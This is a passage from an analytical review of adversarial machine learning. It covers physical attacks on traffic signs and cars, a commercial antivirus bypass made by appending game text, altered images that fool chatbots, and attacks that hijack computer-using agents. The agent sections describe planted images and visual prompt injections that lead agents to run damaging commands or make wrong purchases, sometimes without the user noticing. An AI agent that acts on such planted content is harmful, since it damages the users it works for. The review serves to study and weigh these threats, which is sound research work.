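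The assumption about robust models is very generous to them. For Mądry and colleagues' network, it would give a break-even share of 8.1%, while the measured figures give 14.8%. This doesn't undermine the paper's advice that most companies shouldn't build robust models yet. However, Raff and colleagues wrongly interpret the condition to mean that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. The net benefit is Ap − z, which grows with the ordinary model's accuracy, A.

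They also cite the cost of training, which they say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times as high for a robust model as for a standard one. That seems too high for adversarial training alone, since an attack with ten gradient steps makes each update take about eleven times as much computation. Larger networks and extra data could account for some of the difference.

Next they estimate how likely each kind of attack is for an average company. They consider white-box attacks impractical, because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. An intruder who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead. They rate only evasion with partial or no knowledge as realistic, but they cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. Their probabilities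 are labels such as "low" and "medium", based on their own expert judgement rather than on measurements of risk.

Many of the proposed remedies involve no robust training. A company can require a credit card before anyone uses the model, add simple hand-written rules, or retrain every few months so that old attacks stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions to help estimate p, the share of inputs that are attacks. If they check 3,000 and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%, provided that the checkers would recognise an attack.

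Raff and colleagues applied this reasoning to eight published cases, most of them from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. In-person registration and a cryptographic key would have protected the office better than a more robust face classifier. The exceptions were cases where thieves had already stolen the company's data, or where customers could take the product apart, as they can with antivirus software.

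They recommend that three groups take adversarial attacks seriously now: governments and their suppliers, organisations such as banks where a successful attack pays well, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option as companies fix their ordinary security problems, so they advise other organisations to include robustness in their long-term plans.

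### Small perturbations as a simplified problem

Defenders of the standard test usually say it was never meant to be realistic. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the 2018 paper, suggests that the problem may have become popular partly because one short equation defines it and working on it requires no knowledge of a particular application.

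Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a solution carries over. They took Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ budget of 0.3 despite many attempts, and attacked it under the content-preserving rules:

1. Mark every pixel brighter than 0.7 as part of the digit.
2. Add all pixels within two steps of these, counting horizontally and vertically.
3. Treat everything else as background.
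4. Change the background in any way that makes the network err, and leave the digit alone.

A person can still read the digit easily, but the network's accuracy was 0%. Drawing a straight line at a random angle across each image, without using any knowledge of the network, also caused an error after a median of six tries.

They had expected the defence to fail, since Mądry and colleagues never designed it for such changes. But a score of zero means that the network's resistance to small perturbations gave it no protection here. A better defence of the same kind would not help either. The background changes are so large that a norm limit wide enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, and no classifier should give all of those the same label.

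Gilmer and colleagues cite work by Yash Sharma and Pin-Yu Chen showing that the same MNIST network is vulnerable to small perturbations in other norms. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues note that defending a model against small changes to every pixel doesn't protect it from small rotations. Modern Descartes compares the field to someone who searches thoroughly under a streetlight for a key that is just outside the light.

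Rando and colleagues still describe robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for security. This is correct when the attacker knows the model well, because an attacker who can make any change that preserves the content can also make a small one. Rando and colleagues also argue that researchers who can't solve a narrow, well-defined problem have little hope of solving a broad one. But progress on a necessary condition is useful for security only if the rest of the problem can also be solved, and the methods that work best for small perturbations have contributed little to the rest.

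The better reasons to keep the test don't depend on an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a measure of progress in machine learning that is separate from ordinary performance, because a network that beats people on clean images can do worse under attack than the least informed person. Adversarial training has also helped vision science by giving researchers networks whose perturbations change what people see. Gilmer and colleagues propose that researchers present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning, not to security. They say that an error found by an optimiser is still an error and is worth removing if possible.

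For work that does claim to improve security, they want researchers to start from a real attack. They cite as a good example a spam filter by D. Sculley, Gabriel Wachman and Carla Brodley, designed to catch spam with deliberately misspelled words. They also suggest testing a model on kinds of change that its developers kept out of training, such as lines across the image, because attackers will try things the developers didn't think of.

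Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with no limit on how much an attacker can change a picture. A model has to label pictures as a bird or a bicycle, and may decline to answer when unsure. An attacker may submit any picture that human judges unanimously agree shows a bird or a bicycle, and a single confident mistake breaks the defence. To stop models from always declining, each has to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first model to last 90 days without such a mistake would win half the prize money. The contest is much closer to what real attackers can do, but people have to judge every attack, which the norm limit was meant to avoid.

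By 2025 and 2026, much of the argument had become widely accepted. Raff and colleagues distinguish the scientific value of attack research from its value to companies, much as Rando and colleagues do, and consider the scientific questions worth pursuing even if no real attacks ever occur. Cullen and colleagues recommend treating a robustness certificate as one part of an organisation's risk management, alongside screening rules and human operators.

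Researchers still disagree about what should replace the standard test. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls the norm limit a natural starting point but objects to using the same limit in every direction and for every image. Bartoldson and colleagues' results support that objection, since changes within a limit of 8/255 left some CIFAR-10 images recognisable but not others.

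Research on language models has the opposite problem. People who try to get forbidden content out of a chatbot are unconstrained attackers, like the phone thief. The threat is realistic, but the lack of a limit makes results hard to compare. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that limits on perturbations both reflect an attacker's practical constraints and let researchers compare defences under the same conditions. The norm limit on images is much better for comparing defences than for reflecting what constrains a real attacker.

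## Attacks on physical objects and commercial products

In the standard test, the attacker sets the value of every pixel. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign controls only the sign. The camera, the weather and the car's software also affect what reaches the model.

Studies of such attacks can support claims that a model makes an error, that a product containing the model fails, or that someone is harmed. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, a car that uses the classifier may fail to display or obey the stop sign, and this failure may lead to a crash. Each claim needs its own evidence, but accounts of the research often fail to distinguish them. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) says that a stop sign with stickers "can confuse an autonomous vehicle from any distance and viewpoint",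 although the experiment it describes tested a classifier, not a vehicle.

### Surviving the camera

An adversarial pattern on a sign has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and cameras blur, compress and adjust what they record. The attacker usually doesn't know the model. Even if the model makes a mistake, the rest of the system may compare many video frames, or reject an output in the wrong format, before acting.

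Distance alone can erase a perturbation. Suppose a checkerboard pattern makes alternating pixels eight brightness steps lighter or darker. From twice as far away, each camera pixel covers four squares of the pattern, and the changes average out to zero.

Researchers deal with this by simulating the variation while they design the attack. They no longer maximise the loss on a single image, but its average over many possible views:

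maximise the average over t of L(t(x + δ), y),

where each t is a change such as a rotation, a blur or dimmer light. Suppose one pattern raises the loss by 9 from straight ahead and by nothing from two other angles, while another raises it by 5 from all three. The averages are 3 and 5, so the search prefers the second pattern. Researchers can also penalise colours that a printer can't produce. A good average doesn't guarantee success from every distance, however, and some products give the attacker no room for a weak spot.

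### Stop signs and spectacles

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the first demonstration of a physical attack, in 2016. Lu and colleagues replied that such attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view, but two other groups soon produced attacks that worked despite those changes.

The best known of these attacks uses a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real sign to make a classifier give it a particular wrong label. The attack succeeded in 100% of images taken in laboratory settings and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving vehicle. Both figures are for the classifier the researchers had designed the stickers to fool.

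A classifier names the sign in a picture, but a car also has to find the sign in the scene, which requires a detector. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues reported that the altered signs did not fool leading detectors. The following year, Eykholt's group published stickers that did.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a crime*, attacked face recognition with patterned spectacle frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for someone else. The same group's *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) explains that the researchers restricted the design to frames an ordinary printer could produce. Boing Boing (2016) reported a success rate of "up to 100%" and a cost of $0.22 a pair.

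It also listed Alibaba's system for paying by face among those the glasses could fool. The researchers were more cautious in their abstract, writing that they focused on white-box systems and that similar techniques can work in black-box scenarios. The glasses are therefore strong evidence that face-recognition models err, but the 100% figure doesn't measure how often a stranger could get past a commercial product.

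### Traffic signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, although the researchers had no access to the recognition model. A test of one car can't show how common the weakness is. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the largest test so far in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), using four borrowed or rented cars of different makes from the 2023 and 2024 model years. One car recognises only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

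One study tested the three published hiding attacks that had worked on unfamiliar models in physical tests. These attacks use stickers meant to make a car miss a genuine sign. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. Two of the rebuilt attacks came within about three percentage points of their published success rates, and the third succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the original. The team designed each attack on two public detectors, which gave six altered versions of each sign and 30 combinations of car, sign and attack.

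They drove each combination three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it. Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs, both against the stop sign on the same car. The other 28 failed every time. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers against unfamiliar models.

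At least one commercial product therefore errs reliably under an attack designed without any access to it. However, the same car correctly read all six altered versions of the speed-limit sign. Success on one product is also weak evidence about others. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here.

Wang and colleagues claim that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high. To keep the tested cars anonymous, they name five possible models, and the 33.2% counts every car sold by all five makes, including the one they didn't test. They also ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs about 6% of the time.

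The researchers suggest that the low success rate is partly due to the cars' memory of signs. To test this, they placed a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place.

A hiding attack on such a car has to work every time the car could read the sign, because one correct reading is enough to defeat the attack. An appearing attack, which makes the car see a sign that isn't there, needs to work only once. Suppose a car gets five independent chances to read a sign, and an attack has a 50% chance of working each time. A hiding attack then succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and an appearing attack with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

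Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to rescore the three hiding attacks on public detectors. For each attack, the table gives the share of video frames in which it hid a stop sign and the estimated share of full approaches to the sign in which a car with memory would miss it. "Seeing isn't Believing" and "Fooling the Eyes" are short titles of the papers that introduced the other two attacks.

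| Attack | Known detector, frames | Known detector, approaches | Six other detectors, frames | Six other detectors, approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Seeing isn't Believing | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Fooling the Eyes | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The first row shows how a high average success rate can mislead. Against the known detector, the stickers hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. A car that stores detections from earlier frames would almost always detect the sign before reaching it.

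But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it recognised the stop sign under all six attacks, and the car that missed the sign has it. The calculation also treats each chance to read the sign as independent, but the same stickers in the same light probably tend to work repeatedly or fail repeatedly. Hiding attacks may therefore be easier than the estimates suggest.

The road tests were also run at low speed, which gives a car more chances to read the sign. A car at 5 mph gets six times as many as one at 30 mph. Suppose the sign is readable from 30 metres, the car reads it once a second, and the attack has an 80% chance of fooling each reading. The attack then fools every reading on 5% of approaches at 5 mph and 61% at 30 mph. The rooftop tests may therefore underestimate how well these attacks would work in ordinary traffic.

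Wang and colleagues also tested only hiding attacks on the cars, which are harder than appearing attacks. When they rescored both versions of the attack from "Seeing isn't Believing" on unfamiliar detectors, the hiding version succeeded on 12.4% of approaches and the appearing version on 64.2%. Researchers should test appearing attacks on commercial cars next, since a false stop sign could make a car brake unexpectedly.

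Nobody was harmed in these tests, and they don't measure how likely harm would be. The vulnerable car failed to show a stop sign on its display, but the driver could still see the sign through the windscreen. A crash would require a driver who relied on the display or a driverless car that acted on the same information, and someone who wanted to cause that crash could more easily knock the sign over.

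### A commercial malware detector

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. The firm's researchers added text from a popular video game to the end of malicious files. The files still contained the same malware, but the product now usually judged them safe.

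Skylight reported that its bypass of Cylance's AI antimalware worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The analysis, the attack and the blog post took about a week. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) confirmed that versions from before 21 July were likely to misclassify files using the bypass as harmless. It listed Dridex, Gh0stRAT and Zeus among the malware families that reportedly evaded detection.

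The attack is essentially the spammers' old trick of adding innocent words. It set no limit on the size of the change, and a person comparing the files would have spotted the addition immediately. The researchers didn't need gradients. According to SC Media, they studied the product's engine and model and found a bias in favour of the game, perhaps because Cylance had put the game on a list of safe programs to prevent false alarms. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the attack as a "universal bypass", and even by Skylight's figures the detector still caught about one file in ten.

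The evidence of a product error is much stronger here than for the cars, since Skylight tested hundreds of files on the product itself. The result also fits Raff and colleagues' advice that antivirus makers should take these attacks seriously, because customers can take the product apart. But to harm someone, malware that gets past one detector must still reach a victim's computer, run there and avoid any other defences.

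### Altered images and commercial chatbots

Multimodal models accept both images and text, and an attacker can try to make one describe a picture as something else. The companies behind the leading models don't release the parameters, so researchers rely on transfer. They alter a picture until several public image models represent it much as they do a different picture, then show it to the commercial model. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) also simulate changes in exposure and colour while altering the picture, much as designers of physical attacks do.

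Adversarial images can fool commercial products. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports tests of altered images on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces. All three described a panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are chosen examples, so they show that the products can make such errors, but not how often.

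Success rates depend on how researchers score a model's answers. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each model described both the altered picture and the picture it was supposed to resemble. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and an attack counted as successful if the rating was above 0.5 out of 1.

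This is a looser standard than a wrong label. A description may pass if it mixes details of both pictures or captures only the general scene. In one of the browser examples, the models described a bird as something metallic or scissor-like, which is clearly an error but doesn't quite match the attacker's target. The threshold also varies, and *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* sets it at 0.3 in a test of defences.

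Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the later Claude 4.7. But *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that the small versions of GPT-5 resisted attacks better than those of GPT-4.1. The two results don't conflict, because the second study altered both a picture and its caption and asked the model whether they matched.

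When a chatbot describes an altered picture incorrectly, it is often unclear who would be harmed. Someone who alters a picture and uploads it to a chatbot affects only the answer they receive. The attack becomes dangerous when one person supplies the picture and another relies on the answer, or when a model acts on the picture without human approval.

### Agents that operate computers

An agent connects a model to software that carries out its decisions, such as clicking a button or running a command. This makes an error more serious, but an attack also has to overcome more obstacles. *MIP against Agent* (2025) points out that agents operating a computer have extra components and constraints that the attacker can't control.

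In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an attack gets through each stage. They placed an altered picture on web pages they controlled and gave agents harmless tasks that involved visiting those pages. The picture was meant to make the agent run a damaging command on an isolated test computer, such as one that copies a private key or deletes a folder. They tested five publicly available models in 120 cases each.

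| Model | Produced the attacker's text | Agent accepted it as an action | Intended damage occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS would have ranked as the most vulnerable of the five on text output alone, but its agent never did the intended damage. It tended to click in the wrong place or repeat itself. These errors are a weak defence, because a more capable agent might have carried out the command.

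The conditions favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues used full knowledge of each model to design a separate picture for it, and allowed changes of about 32 brightness steps. All the harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, the window in which it could type the damaging command. The picture had to appear exactly where they had planned. In a control test, it produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 attempts at the planned position and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. After a successful attack, the agent sometimes returned to its original task, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

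An attack that only has to make an agent choose the wrong item can be much more reliable. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered a single product photograph or profile picture so that a shopping or booking agent would pick that listing over its normal choice. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the listing. Across 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site, the success rate averaged 91.9% over four agent set-ups.

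Agents that picked the wrong listing usually went on to complete the task. With SeeAct, one of the agents tested, 90.0% of attacks led to the wrong choice and 86.9% to a completed purchase, booking or selection. Han and colleagues swapped the pictures inside their own browser, so the websites never hosted the replacement pictures and no customers or sellers saw them.

The 91.9% figure depends on full knowledge of the agent and its model, both of which were open. It also comes from the page layouts used to design the attack, although on the public sites new layouts lowered the rate by only 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points. Switching to a model from another family had a much larger effect. The same pictures worked only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on those models, compared with 81.2% to 93.5% on close relatives of the original. An attacker who doesn't know which model a shopper's agent uses would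 therefore usually fail.

An earlier attack also looks weaker when scored by the final click. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues achieved a 67% success rate against web agents by changing under 5% of a page's pixels. When Han and colleagues adapted that attack to their own tasks, it produced the intended click at most 15.6% of the time. The drop probably overstates the original attack's weakness, because the two set-ups differ and researchers have little incentive to optimize a rival's method. The survey also notes that letting an agent reflect or explore more options sometimes made Wu's attacks more successful, since the altered image had more opportunities to influence the agent.

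Simple defences weakened the attack but made the agents much worse at ordinary tasks. Han and colleagues added strong random noise to every product picture, which cut the attack's success rate to 45.7% but reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks from 100% to 58.5%. They also tried giving the items on a page new random labels at every step, so that the attacker couldn't aim for a known answer. Attacks then worked 11.7% of the time, but the agents completed only 15.9% of ordinary tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that training models to use random labels might restore the accuracy, though nobody knows whether the protection would last.

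An attacker can display a deceptive instruction on a web page that people can read too, and so may not need to alter any pixels invisibly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested current defences against such messages, rewriting each message in response to feedback from the defence. The defences remained vulnerable, and messages that worked on one agent also worked on others unchanged. If nobody is watching the agent's screen, readable text would probably suit an attacker better than a perturbation that has to be tailored to the model.

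## What attackers do and what practitioners report

Researchers staged the attacks on cars, chatbots and web agents, so those attacks don't show how often criminals try the same thing. Incident records, company logs and surveys of practitioners are better evidence. Most of this evidence suggests that real attackers rely on simple tricks, but sophisticated attacks would also be the hardest to find in these sources.

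### Incident records

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, in August 2022. The database held over 1,600 reports at the time. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Two years earlier, the research firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoning (tampering with a model's training data).

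The counts are tiny, but a keyword search misses many cases. A news story about pirated boxing matches would probably say that people cropped the picture, and might use neither search term. The database also contains only failures that someone noticed and made public, and victims may never notice a successful evasion. The counts are four years old and predate the wide use of chatbots and agents.

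The known crimes mostly involve simple evasion or ordinary fraud. One example is a tax-office fraud, among the cases that Raff and colleagues took mainly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Nothing in their account of it suggests that the criminals computed a perturbation.

Records of AI security incidents have been slow to improve. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found that there were still no practical standards for collecting incidents, and proposed a set of categories that later became the basis for an industry standard. People applied the categories fairly consistently, but ChatGPT was of limited use, so sorting incidents still takes human work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, says there is still no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents.

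Even a complete list of incidents might not distinguish gradient-based attacks from simple ones, because victims rarely know how the attacker made the input.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a security company's phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to identify features of a web page, such as logos and login forms, and combines their results into a score. When the score is uncertain, the detector passes the page to a human analyst.

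In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers searched these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after inspecting about 4,600 pages. The most common tactics among the 100 were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the name or the logo, and six left out both. Others misspelled words that a detector might look for, such as "Passwrd". Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to confuse software that reads text from images.

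The researchers concluded that attackers use effective, low-effort tactics that are unlikely to come from gradient computations. The study is good evidence that attackers use low-effort tactics, but much weaker evidence that they don't use gradients, because the sample contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. Someone who optimises a page against a detector tries to push its phishing score as low as possible. If this works, the detector passes the page with high confidence and no analyst sees it, so the sample would have left out many of these attacks.

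Choosing the 100 candidates by eye creates a similar problem. A page with an invisible perturbation looks like any other phishing page, so it could easily have been among the 4,500 the researchers discarded. They say the discarded pages were merely unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo, but a person can't always tell from a screenshot why a classifier has low confidence.

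The 100 pages also don't show whether a phisher blurred a logo on a hunch or ran a search for the blur that lowered the score most. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that this is extremely difficult to prove and that only the attacker could say for certain. They are still confident that the phishers didn't run such a search, because someone who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to compute anything.

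Phishers couldn't see the detector's score. To learn anything, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product, visit their own page and wait to see whether it was blocked. This makes an optimised attack harder and supports the researchers' conclusion. But nobody knows how well the simple tactics worked, since the analysts may have caught most of these pages.

### Facebook's four layers

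Fooling a classifier may achieve little if it is only one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, describe what happens when a spammer tries to post a pornographic image with a link on Facebook. The post has to get through four layers:

1. Automation: is a script or bot doing the posting? This layer also blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need.
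2. Access: did the user obtain permission to post legitimately, or is the account fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave like a spammer's, for instance by posting unusually fast?
4. Application: does the post contain forbidden content? This layer includes the deep-learning classifiers that research papers usually attack.

Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of spam, independently of the others. One spam post in 10,000 then gets through all four. A perfect attack on the content classifier would raise this to one in 1,000, because the other three layers would still block 99.9% of the spammer's posts.

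Spammers also get little useful feedback. They usually can't tell which layer stopped them, and the same post may lead to a ban, a test to prove they are human, or no immediate response. The layers also share information, so Facebook may let a slightly suspicious account through but limit how often it can post.

This is a convincing reason to doubt that a better attack on one classifier would help a professional spammer. Each post earns very little, so the spammer has to send many, and the first three layers are good at catching high-volume posting. The argument is less convincing for an ordinary user who posts a single forbidden picture from a real account. That person looks legitimate to the first three layers, so the content classifier is the main obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the fourth layer to come from real users acting on a small scale. They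 give no catch rates for any layer, so outsiders can't check how well the system works.

### Expertise, time and queries

Researchers often measure the effort a black-box attack takes by the number of queries it needs. A 2021 phishing contest showed that this can be misleading. Contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages so that each page still looked the same but all seven detectors gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams got a perfect score, and the tie went to the team that had used the fewest queries.

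| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, two scientists from Kaspersky | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd, one person | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The fourth-placed team used about 31 times as many queries as the winners. But the winners' method relied on detailed knowledge of web pages, while the fourth-placed team seems to have automated most of the work. The person in third place finished a month before the winners. The public leaderboard also affected the results, since later teams knew how many queries they had to beat. The winners said they had considered training copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few the leader had used.

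Apruzzese and colleagues estimate that the winners took eight times as long as the third-placed contestant. The correct figure in person-days is seven, since the winners were two people who took 42 days and the third-placed contestant was one person who took 12. Nobody recorded how many hours anyone worked. The contest is good evidence that expertise can replace queries, but it doesn't show how much time that takes.

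Real phishers would find both approaches harder. A system like Facebook's would probably block 10,000 automated queries, and the contest's detectors returned an exact probability, which the phishers in the log study never saw.

A malware contest the year before had a similar result. Some contestants built detectors, and others then tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The winning detector stopped 77% of the malware submitted and included a defence against attackers who query it repeatedly. The winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector, mainly by hiding each program inside another. This method, like adding text to malware in the Cylance bypass, required knowledge of how detectors examine files but no gradients.

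### The economic argument

In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples weren't his team's first priority. His colleague Konstantin Berlin, who led the team, argued that cybercrime is a business, and that computing the perturbation costs an attacker much less than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable pattern. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale, forcing the attacker to rewrite the tool.

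Suppose a phishing page costs $1 to put up and earns $50 if it gets past the detector. Blurring the logo works 20% of the time, for an average profit of $9 a page. An optimising tool works 80% of the time, for an average profit of $39 a page, but costs $10,000 to build. The phisher has to put up about 333 pages before the tool becomes more profitable than blurring. If the defenders learn to recognise the tool's output after 200 pages, the phisher would have made more money by blurring logos.

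Battista Biggio, who helped develop gradient attacks on malware detectors in 2013, replied that he and his colleagues had never claimed to bypass a complete antivirus product, and had wanted to show that some kinds of detector are much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides were talking about different threats, since Sophos worries about large-scale attacks and many research papers describe a subtle attacker with a particular target. An attacker who needs to get only one file into one company can succeed even if Sophos recognises the next 200.

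Berlin's argument also depends on the cost of engineering, which has probably fallen since 2022 because AI agents can now write much of the code. If an agent cuts the example tool's cost to $1,000, about 33 pages are enough to justify building it. Being blocked after 200 pages is then a minor loss, and the phisher can have the agent build another version.

AutoAdvExBench provides some evidence that agents can do this kind of work, but its agents had each defence's code and could check whether an attack had worked. An agent attacking Facebook or the phishing detector would have neither advantage, and automating the programming wouldn't reveal how those systems work. Agents can also reduce the work needed for simple attacks, for example by producing thousands of pages with differently altered logos. As long as simple attacks work, criminals may use agents to launch more of them. Defenders can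 also automate some of their work.

The argument that these attacks take too much engineering effort is therefore weaker than it was, especially for products such as antivirus software that an attacker can buy and test in private. It still has considerable force where attackers can't see how the system responds.

### What research papers assume

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. About half dealt with evasion. Images were the test data in 63%, while only 5% used malware, phishing or network intrusions, where attackers are known to be active. Nearly 80% tested a model without the other parts of a working system, and only 20% included a system in real use. None of those real systems hid its operation from the attacker, as Facebook's spam filter does.

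Some of this improved between 2019 and 2021. The share of papers that used images fell from over 75% to about 50%. The share that measured the resources needed for an attack or defence rose from under 30% to over 60%, although these papers usually measured computing time or queries and rarely human effort. The review covers only security conferences, not the much larger machine learning literature.

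Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do with their systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion, and 34.6% reported enough access for black-box evasion. The researchers then compared the number of queries the systems allowed with the number 11 published black-box attacks needed.

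| Queries | Share of systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few systems set their query limit at the number most of the attacks need, but an attack also works on any system with a higher limit. An attack that needs 1,000 queries is possible on about 24% of the systems, and one that needs only a handful is possible on up to 44%. Reducing the number of queries an attack needs could therefore expose many more systems.

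These figures measure access, not successful attacks. They may also understate the danger, because the survey counted a company's clients as insiders, and a criminal can become a client, for example by buying an antivirus product.

### What practitioners say

The best-known survey comes from Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. They went through a list of attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose the theft of a model. Only two chose adversarial examples, and none chose the physical kind, perhaps because none of the organisations made anything like cars or drones. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.)

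An organisation that ranks poisoning first may still worry about adversarial examples, so these answers don't measure concern very well. Many interviewees also knew little about the subject. Only five organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. Many security analysts assumed that companies such as Google and Facebook had made their machine-learning software resistant to attack.

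Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning, two by poisoning and three by evasion. In one evasion case, people sent spam to improve their job search. The other two were errors by self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The remaining 19 respondents described data breaches or ordinary security problems, or gave too little detail to classify.

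None of the five participants described a gradient-based attack. Another participant described users who tried different comments to learn what a spam filter would block, then shared their findings. This is black-box evasion done by hand. The participant mentioned it only in an answer about a different kind of attack, so asking directly about incidents can still miss real ones.

In this survey, participants who had experienced a circumvention were not measurably more worried about any particular attack, but those who already knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried. Concern may therefore depend more on prior knowledge of attacks than on the danger to participants' systems. This makes low concern weaker evidence of low risk, and greater concern among experts isn't proof of greater risk either.

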